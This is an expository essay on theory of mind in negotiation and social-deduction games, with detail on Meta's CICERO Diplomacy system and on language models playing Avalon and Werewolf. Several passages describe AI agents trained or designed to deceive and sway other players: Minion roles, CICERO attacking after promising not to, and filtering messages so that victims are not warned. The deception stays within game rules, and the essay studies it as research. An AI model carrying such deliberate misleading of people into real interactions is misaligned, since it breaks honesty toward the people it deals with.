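# Modeling other players' beliefs and intentions in negotiation and social-deduction games

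## How these games test whether a player can model other minds

Negotiation and social-deduction games reward players for working out what others know, want and plan, and for shaping what others believe. In Diplomacy, a board game of conquest, players make private agreements that the rules don't enforce. In Avalon and Werewolf, a few players hold secret roles and try to pass as ordinary members while everyone talks, accuses and votes. Chess requires much less of this, because both players see the whole board and a strong move is usually strong against any opponent.

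Artificial-intelligence researchers turned to these games for that reason. CICERO, the system that Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, made the subject prominent, and much of the work since then has used large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) as players. The researchers want to know how much theory of mind such a system has. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use those attributions to predict or change what others do.

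### Beliefs, intentions and deception

From here on, a player's *belief* is the probability they assign to each possible hidden role or plan of another player. An *intention* is a plan that a player means to carry out. *Deception* is an attempt to give another player a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. In *AvalonBench*, a test in which language models play against simple scripted players, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) use the word a little more broadly, to mean hiding one's identity and motives during discussion.

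A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise of support has not necessarily deceived anyone, since she may have made it in good faith and changed her mind after hearing a better offer. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper on CICERO, when they labelled human players' messages with the moves each sender had in mind. The moves the sender later played were an unreliable label, because the sender might have lied or changed plans after a later message.

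Predicting a player and influencing one are separate skills, and psychology's classic test covers only the first. In that test a child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and left the room, and that somebody then moved it. Where will Sally look? *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), which introduced the persuasion task MindGames, objects that the child is a spectator with no part in the story. It also objects that the right answer is available without a thought about Sally's mind, from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone who grasps how Sally's beliefs produce her search could do more than predict it. She could change where Sally looks by changing what Sally believes, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) treats this capacity to plan interventions on another mind as a central part of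 human theory of mind. (A neighbouring pair of terms, literal and functional theory of mind, separates predicting others from acting well on the prediction.)

### The rules of the three games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and whoever controls 18 centres wins. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, on any subject. Then everyone writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army over water, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another player. Support decides most fights, because a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. Players therefore need one another's help, but only one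 can win outright, and nobody learns whether an ally kept a promise until the orders are revealed. Games that mix gains from cooperation with gains from betrayal in this way are called mixed-motive games.

Many Diplomacy games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The average score across the seven players is one seventh, or 14.3 per cent, which is the baseline for judging any result. Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal to each other only through their moves.

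Avalon divides the players into a Good team and a smaller Evil team. The Evil players know one another, while an ordinary Good player, called a Servant, knows only their own role. There are up to five quests. For each, a leader proposes a party and everyone votes openly on it. If a majority approves, the party's members secretly choose to pass or fail the quest. The players learn only how many chose "fail", and one is normally enough to make the quest fail. Evil wins if three quests fail. In the basic game, Good wins if three succeed. The full game adds Merlin, a Good player who knows who the Evil players are, and the Assassin, an Evil player. After a third successful quest, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and Evil wins if the guess is correct.

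Merlin therefore has to steer the Servants without seeming to know anything. Light and colleagues give an example in which a player names two others as Evil after one failed quest and argues for a party without either of them. The Assassin correctly identifies that player as Merlin because the analysis was too good to have come from a Servant.

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is simpler. The werewolves know each other and kill one player each night. By day the survivors talk and vote somebody out. The villagers win when they have removed every wolf, and the wolves win when they equal the remaining villagers in number. Common versions add a seer, who learns one player's side each night, and a doctor, who can shield one player from the night's attack. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, sort such games by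 how they reveal hidden information. Avalon does so through a formal record of proposals, votes and quest results, while Werewolf does so through accusations, votes and deaths, so Werewolf players have to rely far more on what people say.

### What one accusation is worth

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-player example to show how much follows from the rules alone. Two of the players, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, are Evil. Alice and Bob went on the first quest, Carol and Dave went on the second, and both quests failed. Each failed party must contain at least one Evil player, so each contains exactly one. This leaves four of the ten possible Evil pairs: Alice with Carol, Alice with Dave, Bob with Carol, and Bob with Dave. Eve is in none of them, so she is certainly Good. The four pairs are equally likely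 and each of the other players appears in two, so each of those players is Evil with probability 0.5.

Rahimirad and colleagues also assume that an Evil player sabotages a quest 70 per cent of the time. This rate doesn't affect the answer, because every remaining possibility requires two sabotages by two lone Evil players, so its probability is multiplied by the same 0.49. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, failed to recognise that Eve could not be Evil, though larger models of the same period could solve the puzzle.

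A program can use quest results to narrow down players' roles without a theory of mind. One of the scripted players in AvalonBench keeps a list of every possible assignment of roles and removes those that a quest result rules out.

Then Alice accuses Bob. Suppose that a Good Alice would do so with probability 0.9 and an Evil Alice with probability 0.6. (An Evil Alice knows that Bob is Good, and some Evil players prefer not to draw attention to themselves with a false charge.) Bayes' rule gives Eve her new belief:

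P(Alice is Evil, given the accusation) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

Bob's probability rises to 0.6, since exactly one of the pair is Evil, and Carol and Dave stay at 0.5. If Carol is Good, she already knows, unlike Eve, that Dave is Evil, but she cannot prove it because Dave would make the same accusation against her.

The calculation rests on the 0.9 and the 0.6, and no rule of the game supplies them. They describe how Good and Evil players behave. In the vocabulary of the field they are parts of a *policy*, a probability distribution over the actions that a player may take in a given situation. If the Good rate stays at 0.9, Eve's conclusion varies with the rate that she attributes to Evil players:

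| Rate at which an Evil Alice accuses | Chance that she is Evil if she accuses | Chance that she is Evil if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

In the second row, Eve's probability that Alice is Evil is 0.4 if Alice accuses and 0.8 if she stays silent, so an Evil Alice has good reason to accuse. Evil players who notice this will accuse more often. Once they accuse as often as Good players do, neither an accusation nor silence carries any information. If they accuse more often than Good players, accusing becomes slightly suspicious, and some of them will go quiet again. If Eve still assumes that Evil players accuse at a rate of 0.6 after they have moved to 0.9, she will trust Alice more than she should when Alice accuses.

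Here Alice is reasoning about Eve's reasoning about Alice. The usual way to count such layers, set out in *Logic in the Lab* (2013), starts at zero for facts about the world and adds one for each mind in the chain. "Alice knows that Bob is Good" is a first-order thought, and "Alice thinks that Eve thinks that Bob is Evil" is second-order. A liar needs something like second-order reasoning because she is trying to change what another player thinks. Rahimirad and colleagues make the same distinction. They built their Avalon player to detect deception, which they count as first-order, and left producing deception for later because it needs second-order reasoning.

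In principle the chain has no end. In the example it settles at 0.9, an equilibrium in game theory, because an Evil Alice gains nothing by accusing more or less often. Real players often stop reasoning well before they reach the equilibrium. *Logic in the Lab* cites several studies in which both adults and children had trouble with second-order reasoning in games. If the Evil player is a beginner who accuses only 60 per cent of the time, an Eve who assumes perfect play ignores good evidence. She needs a model of the people she is playing with, which she cannot calculate from the rules.

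### Why practice against oneself is not enough

In *self-play*, a system trains against copies of itself. Programs mastered chess, Go and poker this way. Theory explains why this worked in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Sound self-play methods converge on an equilibrium strategy in these games, and in a balanced game a player who uses one will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. She may miss a chance to exploit a weak opponent, but she doesn't need to know anything about her opponent to break even.

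With a third player, equilibrium play no longer guarantees that you are protected, even if the game is still zero-sum. When one opponent departs from the equilibrium, another may gain at your expense. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the game rewards cooperation. Self-play still produced very strong agents for six-player poker, where players gain little by helping each other. Cooperation is much more valuable in Diplomacy, and it depends on shared conventions, of which there may be any number. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate only with their own copies would almost certainly not develop English, and would be useless partners for an English speaker.

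The same thing happens when players can't talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, DORA had learned to play well among copies of itself, but a single DORA did poorly against six agents built from human games. One of those agents did extremely badly against six DORAs.

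A 2022 tournament with people confirmed this. The Meta group entered four agents in 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA averaged 13 per cent, just under an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two agents named Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third. They had also trained by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from an *anchor policy*, a prediction of what a human would do, learned from human games. With 50 games per agent, the margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck. Starting from human data and then letting self-play run freely was not enough either, because agents trained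 that way drifted from human conventions as training went on.

Research on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with no hidden roles and no talk, gives similar but weaker evidence. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of a human player, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern also held with real people, though less strongly. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), when a person sets plates down on several counters, agents that can perform every step of the recipe may stand in a corner, or pick up and put down the same onion.

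Varied training may fix some of this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that an agent trained with many different partners in many different kitchens coordinated better with people than earlier methods did, in a study with 73 participants on two kitchen layouts. It is less clear whether variety could replace human data in games that involve talk and promises, because self-trained partners, however varied, have no particular reason to speak English or to take offence at a betrayal as a person would.

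### Winning, reading and influencing

Studies of these games report three kinds of measure. The simplest is winning, measured by the share of games won or the average score. It is the hardest measure to fake because it depends on the results of everything a player does, but it is weak evidence of why a player won or how well any one member of a team played. Results also need to be compared with a baseline for each role. When scripted players filled both sides in AvalonBench, Good won 38.2 per cent of games and Evil won 61.8 per cent, so a language model that wins 60 per cent of its games is far above the baseline as Good but slightly below it as Evil.

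*Social reading* is how accurately a player identifies the hidden roles or plans of others. The experimenter can stop a game, show the player what has happened so far and ask who is Evil. An easier method is to count how often a player votes against real enemies, but *Beyond Survival* (2025), a study of language models in Werewolf, points out that players may vote deceptively. A wolf who votes with the village against a fellow wolf scores worse on this measure despite having read the other players correctly. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because in a five-player game with two Evil players, someone who calls everyone Good is right 60 per cent of the time without identifying either Evil player.

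*Social influence* is how often other players change their votes or moves in the direction that a player wants. Measuring it requires comparing what they did with what they would have done otherwise. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison in Avalon by having the other agents vote on a proposed party twice, first without hearing from the agent under test and then after reading one message from it. The shift between the two votes is the effect of the message.

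The same group's experiments show how much results can differ between measures. They used reinforcement learning to further train small language models, with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, while fixed language models played the other seats. When they rewarded only winning, progress was erratic, and the average reward in Werewolf peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. When they rewarded correct inference instead, the models they tested became better at it, and one model's accuracy in naming each Avalon player's team rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Messages in the Avalon voting test also became more effective, with gains of 10.6 to 21.3 per cent depending on the model. Gains in influence over individual votes were less even, ranging from 2.1 to 28.7 per cent when they trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf. The Minion knows who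 the werewolf is and must turn suspicion on someone else.

Of the four Avalon roles that Zhang and colleagues trained on wins alone, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. They attribute this to the game's rules, because an Assassin's success depends largely on working out who Merlin is. The trained Assassin barely spoke during the quests, giving short replies of agreement and saving its effort for the final guess. It reads other players well but hardly tries to influence them.

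Trying to influence other players without working out their roles can do harm. In a separate test with no further training, Zhang and colleagues prompted the Good players in Werewolf to plan how they would sway the others, and one model's win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When they also prompted the model to write down its beliefs about who the wolves were, its win rate rose to 34 per cent. This is probably because a persuasive villager who suspects the wrong player gets other villagers killed.

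Influence also depends on who is listening. Rahimirad and colleagues found that Good agents won less often when they ran on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama than on the 70-billion version. Judging from the chat logs, the larger model tended to give in when an Evil player simply asked to join the party. Success against such listeners is very little evidence that a player can persuade people.

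### What a rating can and cannot compare

Many studies condense wins and losses into an *Elo rating*, the system that chess players use. If A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the score that A can expect against B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, prints the same relation as a table in its rating regulations, with 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points. After each game a rating moves by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. With the factor of 20 that FIDE uses for most established players, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

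The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models by having them set puzzles for each other, fixes one arbitrarily chosen model at 1000 and fits the other ratings around it. A model's rating of 1500 in a pool of models therefore can't be compared with a person's rating of 1500 on a chess site. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviews the chess ratings that researchers have reported for language models, finds that most come from games against bots, and concludes that they can't be fairly compared with ratings from platforms where people play.

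Games between the two groups would put them on one scale, as the 2022 Diplomacy tournament did for its four agents and their human opponents. In that tournament, the better Diplodocus agent was rated 181 and DORA −20. Without such games, even the order of the players may be wrong. Agents built from human play come last when they play against copies of DORA, so ratings from that pool would rank DORA first, although it finished 32nd when it played against people.

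## CICERO: inferring plans from conversation in Diplomacy

The Diplodocus agents did well among people without exchanging messages with them. CICERO, from the same group at Meta, plays the full game, including negotiation, and sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Bakhtin and colleagues published the system in *Science*, online on 22 November 2022.

CICERO is built around a planner and a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will order this turn, and it chooses CICERO's own orders based on those predictions. It then gives the language model an *intent*, a set of moves for CICERO and the player it is about to message, and the language model drafts messages consistent with those moves. Filters discard bad drafts. CICERO replans after each message it sends or receives, and at the end of the turn it enters the orders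 from its latest plan.

### Learning to write messages

The website webDiplomacy.net gave the team records of 125,261 games, with names and other personal details removed. Players exchanged 12,901,662 messages in 40,408 of these games. The team fine-tuned R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on internet text, to predict each message in the Diplomacy records. R2C2 is much smaller than the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters that Rahimirad and colleagues used to play Avalon.

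To predict a message from one player to another, the model received a long text listing the sender's conversations with all six other players, the recent orders, the position on the board, the time since the last message and the sender's skill on a scale from 1 to 5. During play the team always set the skill to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players. The model was weaker at writing the first message of a game because it had no earlier conversation to go on. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, people preferred the version with the inserted examples in 73 per cent of cases.

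A model trained this way writes what a good player might have written in the same position. Its messages won't necessarily ask for the moves CICERO needs or describe the moves CICERO is about to make. The team therefore wanted to control what each message was about, which required a few million examples of messages paired with the plans behind them.

### Attaching a plan to every old message

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if neither said anything more after it. Players on the website had not written these plans down, and the team could not simply use the orders they went on to play, because players lie and change their minds. So the team trained a separate program, the intent model, to infer the plans.

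The team wanted to train the intent model only on turns in which players had meant what they wrote, so that lies would not distort it. No one had marked the lies in the 40,000 games, but lies tend to provoke complaints. The team therefore used each turn's conversation and the orders that followed to calculate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". It removed the 5 per cent of turns most likely to draw such a message and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

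To account for players changing their minds, the intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented line from each player reading "I've entered those orders." It therefore predicted moves as if the two players had just reached an agreement. To predict the recipient's moves, it used only the messages between the two players.

Members of the team then labelled 194 messages by hand. "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for instance, got the order that sends the army in Munich to Burgundy. They counted how often the predicted moves included the right orders:

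| Version of the intent model | Predictions that include the labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| With the two invented lines of agreement as well | 93% |
| With training on "truthful" turns only as well | 97% |

Most of the improvement came from the steps unrelated to lying. Removing the suspicious turns added four points, or about eight of the 194 messages. The test also covers only messages that point to definite orders, so it gives little evidence of how well the labels fit messages that merely flatter or reassure.

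The team then retrained the language model on the labelled messages, with each message's intent added to its input. During play, the planner supplies the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in an opening position with CICERO as England. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, the model wrote a message asking France for support into Belgium. When the plan was to land in Norway while sending a fleet against Russia in the Barents Sea, its message to Germany described both moves. Its message to Russia asked only whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway, and the model wrote exactly the same message when the plan contained no attack.

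### Why imitation was not enough

The planner starts from an anchor policy, which comes from a program that imitates people. Like the intent model, this program learned from the website's games to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation, so the anchor policy changes with every message.

The imitation program is easy to fool on its own. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which it gave England a probability of about 94 per cent of landing an army in Norway, the natural move. They then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to land in Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the program now gave Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. In the human games it learned from, people rarely wrote such thanks unless there had been an agreement, so it had learned that thanks predict the move. Meta AI's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022),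 gives a similar example, in which an opponent gets a unit out of Paris by saying he is glad everyone has agreed it will leave.

A human player would notice that landing in Belgium was a bad idea. The planner needs a way to weigh what people usually do after such a conversation against what would be good for them.

### How piKL weighs habit against advantage

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the method that CICERO uses, which they call piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a price for behaving unlike a typical human. If π is the player's policy and τ is the anchor policy, the player tries to maximise

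U(π) = (expected value of π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

The expected value is the share of the final score that the player can expect, where an equal share is 0.143. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that τ makes rare. The number λ (lambda) sets the price. Write Q(a) for the expected value of action a. One policy then gives the best compromise, and it has a simple form:

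π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has promised not to attack a neighbour. In similar conversations, people have kept the deal 80 per cent of the time and attacked the other 20 per cent. Keeping the deal is worth 0.10 and attacking is worth 0.14. With λ at 0.05, the weight for keeping the deal is 0.8 × exp(0.10/0.05) = 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91, and the weight for attacking is 0.2 × exp(0.14/0.05) = 0.2 × 16.44 = 3.29. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.64 for keeping the deal and 0.36 for attacking. With λ at 0.01, the probabilities are 0.07 and 0.93.

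When λ is 0.05, the player's utility is highest with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. Following the anchor exactly has an expected value of 0.108 and no penalty. Attacking for certain has an expected value of 0.14, but its divergence from the anchor is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, so the penalty is 0.08 and the utility is only 0.06. The mixture has an expected value of 0.114 and a penalty of 0.003, so its utility is 0.111.

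Brown and colleagues explain λ as the gain at which the odds of choosing the better action over the alternative are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the anchor. In the example, the attack gains 0.04, so if λ were also 0.04, the odds of an attack would rise from 0.25 to 0.68.

So far the values have been fixed, but in a real position they depend on what the other player does. If the neighbour expects the attack and covers the border, attacking is worth less. piKL therefore runs in rounds. In each round it calculates every player's values from the current predictions for the others, applies the formula, and averages the result with those of all earlier rounds. Suppose that in the second round the neighbour's defence cuts the value of attacking from 0.14 to 0.08. The formula then gives the attack a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.36, and the average over the two rounds is 0.25. Jacob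 and colleagues prove that the process converges to an equilibrium, where each player's policy is the best available given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor.

The method was tested in several games, including no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation program when each played against six copies of that program. With λ at 0.001, it was stronger still and beat planning without an anchor on both score and accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

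In chess, a comparable method predicted people's moves more accurately than imitation did, by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for players rated around 1900. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players look further ahead, so a model that also looks ahead describes them better. In Diplomacy, planning made play stronger but did not predict people's moves more accurately than imitation.

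### Several kinds of player at once

No single λ fits everyone. Some people honour almost any deal and others attack as soon as it pays. In their work on no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values and read each value as a type of player. CICERO uses six, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3, and treats them as equally likely. In the example of the promise, they give these predictions:

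| λ | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.096 | 0.28 |
| 0.031 | 0.48 |
| 0.010 | 0.94 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Average of the six | 0.65 |

The average is far from the 0.2 that imitation alone would give, because half of the assumed types would almost always attack. The numbers would be somewhat different in play. The team raised every λ in positions where the outcome was very uncertain, because it had noticed that people seemed less sensitive to a given difference in value there. It also multiplied every λ by ten on the first turn, so that CICERO would expect and play the wide variety of openings that people use.

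For its own orders, CICERO uses a single λ of 0.003, lower than most of the values it attributes to other players. It picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a). If CICERO itself had made the promise in the example, keeping the deal would score 0.099 and attacking 0.135, so it would attack. Even with the human odds at four to one in favour of keeping the deal, CICERO would attack if doing so were worth only 0.004 more, or less than half a percentage point of the final score. CICERO's own messages therefore decide its orders only when the alternatives are nearly equal in value.

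The combination makes sense for winning, since a player who knows how others behave doesn't need to play like them. But it means that CICERO's model of other players is much more human-like than its own choice of orders.

### Who knows what

Diplomacy conversations are private, so a prediction about a player should reflect only what that player has heard. If CICERO, playing Italy, has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, France cannot react to that discussion. Running piKL on all seven players at once would treat every conversation as common knowledge.

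CICERO plans with one other player at a time. To plan with Austria, for example, it builds anchor policies for itself and Austria from their messages to each other, the board and recent orders, then runs 256 rounds of piKL between the two. In each round, a faster program that ignores conversation chooses moves for the other five players. CICERO repeats this with each remaining player, which gives it a separate prediction for each of the six other players.

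Each of these runs also produces a policy for CICERO, which is roughly what the partner should expect CICERO to do. This policy uses the same six values of λ because the partner does not know which type CICERO is. In the Avalon example, this corresponds to Eve working out both how Alice is likely to behave and what Alice expects of Eve. The planner gets this second-order estimate from the equilibrium calculation, without explicitly representing anyone's beliefs about beliefs.

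Predicting each of the other six players' orders separately misses the deals they have made with one another. Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO can't know which. If its planner treated the two players as independent, many of the combinations it considered would have Germany supporting a move that France was not making. The planner therefore draws 1,000 combinations of orders for the six players and gives more weight to those that resemble the orders of coordinated players. CICERO then chooses its own orders as the best response to this weighted set.

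This planning requires a value for each position that might result. The website's records contained only about 100,000 final results, which is few for such a noisy quantity, so the team trained a value program by self-play, with a penalty for drifting from human play. Simulating conversations in those practice games would have taken far too much computation, so the copies played without exchanging messages. To preserve the effects of talk, the team used an anchor that predicts the orders of all seven players together. Deals between players affect their orders, so a program that learns the joint pattern picks up the coordination without reading the messages. In simulated games against six coordinated imitation agents, CICERO scored 55 per cent with the new value program and 47 per cent with the one from the no-press agents. When the other agents did not coordinate, it scored slightly lower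 with the new program, at 22 per cent compared with 26 per cent.

### Lies without a lie detector

An incoming message changes CICERO's anchor policy for the sender. piKL then shifts the prediction towards whatever would benefit that player, so a promise counts for less if keeping it would hurt the sender. CICERO never classifies the message as true or false. The suspicion scores served only to clean the training data, and the planner has no equivalent.

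This protects CICERO from the false thanks about Belgium. Suppose that after Russia's message, the imitation program assigns a probability of 85 per cent to Belgium and 15 per cent to Norway. With λ at 0.003, CICERO would still choose Norway if it was worth just over 0.005 more.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the method with a position in which CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. CICERO has just proposed a truce, which would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. They then tried three replies from England.

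In one case, England accepts and offers to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. The planner then estimates an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. CICERO, playing France, moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In another scenario, England refuses, complaining that France has been fighting all game and might well stab again. The planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent. CICERO uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.

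In the remaining case, England agrees only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Leaving both would expose CICERO too much, so the planner rejects that condition. CICERO still pulls the fleet back, as it did when England simply accepted, but keeps the armies where they can defend.

England agrees enthusiastically but also makes a demand that would weaken France, and CICERO bases its orders on that point on the board position. It never considers whether England was lying, and the answer would not have changed what it should do with its armies. This is the main attraction of the approach, because a lie detector would report that a promise was probably false without answering the harder question of what the liar will do instead.

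These cases were picked to explain the system, so they don't show how often it judges a partner correctly. piKL discounts a promise only as far as its value estimates show a gain from breaking it, so a player who attacks out of spite, or who gives up a little now for a large gain later that the value program misses, will look more trustworthy than they are. Past betrayals do affect the prediction, since the imitation program reads the earlier messages and orders, but only as far as it has learned from human games what betrayal usually leads to.

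### From a plan to a message

When CICERO writes to another player, its own half of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to play. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule to make CICERO as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, but they recognised that CICERO may therefore tell a victim about an attack.

The recipient's half is a proposal, which the planner chooses from moves that the recipient might make and that a person might suggest at this point in the conversation. To qualify, a move must be at least a tenth as probable as the most likely move, both in the piKL prediction and in a model of what people tend to talk about. CICERO proposes the qualifying move that is best for itself. Because piKL gives weight to moves that benefit the player making them, the list can include a good move that the recipient had not thought of.

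The language model then writes drafts, many of which contradict earlier messages, discuss impossible moves or miscount units. Sixteen classifiers filter out this nonsense. The team trained them to distinguish real human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages with the wrong country substituted or with half of the words blanked out and filled in by a weaker model. The classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages marked by experts, and they rejected 53 per cent of all drafts in the league games. Simpler rules block repeated messages, most very short ones, insults, and about a hundred words and phrases. The blocked words include "timezone" and "internet", because the model had learned to chat about life outside the game, which CICERO does not have.

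Another filter compares the draft with the plan. It uses the imitation program to estimate how likely CICERO's intended orders are before and after the draft, and rejects a draft that makes them noticeably less likely. In the test set, only 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of them (65 per cent) but also removed about a quarter of the other messages.

The last major filter estimates how a message would affect the recipient. For each of eight drafts, the planner predicts the recipient's response and calculates what CICERO's intended orders would then be worth. If these values differ enough, CICERO discards the three worst drafts and sends one of the other five at random. The team set the threshold so that this would happen in about 15 per cent of cases. When experts compared a kept draft with a rejected one and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62 per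 cent of the time, slightly better than chance. This filter is the closest CICERO comes to planning an effect on someone's mind. It also makes CICERO less likely to reveal its attacks, because a message that warns the victim scores badly.

Another program decides whether to message a player at all. The best 5 per cent of players on the website sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average, so imitating the average player would have made CICERO send too few. The team added rules that made it try to contact every other player at the start of each turn in the first two game years, and to message any player with whom it planned coordinated moves.

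### Did the parts help?

Two expert Diplomacy players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations from human games. One was the full model, one was given the board but no intent, and one was given only the conversation.

| Model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
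| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding intents helped most with fitting the plan, as expected. The model without them still matched the plan five times out of six, perhaps because many Diplomacy messages are too vague to contradict anything. The gain in quality from adding intents was ten messages out of 126. Two of the paper's authors rated the messages, using situations they had picked because they found them interesting. They did not know which model had written each message, which removes the most obvious source of bias.

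Simulated games gave the design less support. Brown and colleagues put one agent against six copies of an agent that only imitates people, with 280 games per pairing. CICERO averaged 32.0 per cent. Its score fell to 25.8 per cent without its self-play value program and 13.7 per cent without sending any messages, so planning and talking both mattered. But a version without intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4 per cent.

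The imitation agents had learned that friendly players write often, so they cooperated with anyone who wrote a lot, whatever the messages contained. Against six copies of CICERO, a CICERO without intents or filters scored 14.5 per cent, close to an equal share among seven players. Brown and colleagues conclude that such simulations are a poor test of dialogue. That seems right, but it leaves the judgement of two raters on 126 positions as the evidence for the value of intents. Nobody measured how much intents helped CICERO win against people.

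### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. The league used a fast format with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game took less than two hours. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so the team ran each of CICERO's six conversations on a separate machine. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

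CICERO's average score was 25.8 per cent, which Bakhtin and colleagues described as "more than double" the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 human opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so the opponents' average follows from CICERO's. CICERO scored about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3 per cent.

CICERO ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. The supplement lists scores for 83 participants, of whom 37 played only once, and CICERO came fourth among the other 46. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35.1 per cent over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

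This is strong play by the standards of that league. The exact average is uncertain because 40 games is a small sample when one good or bad alliance can decide the result, but nearly doubling an equal share over that many games would take a great deal of luck. It is harder to say what produced the result, because CICERO is a strong tactician even when silent and the league had no silent version for comparison. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later tried to separate its tactics from its communication in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

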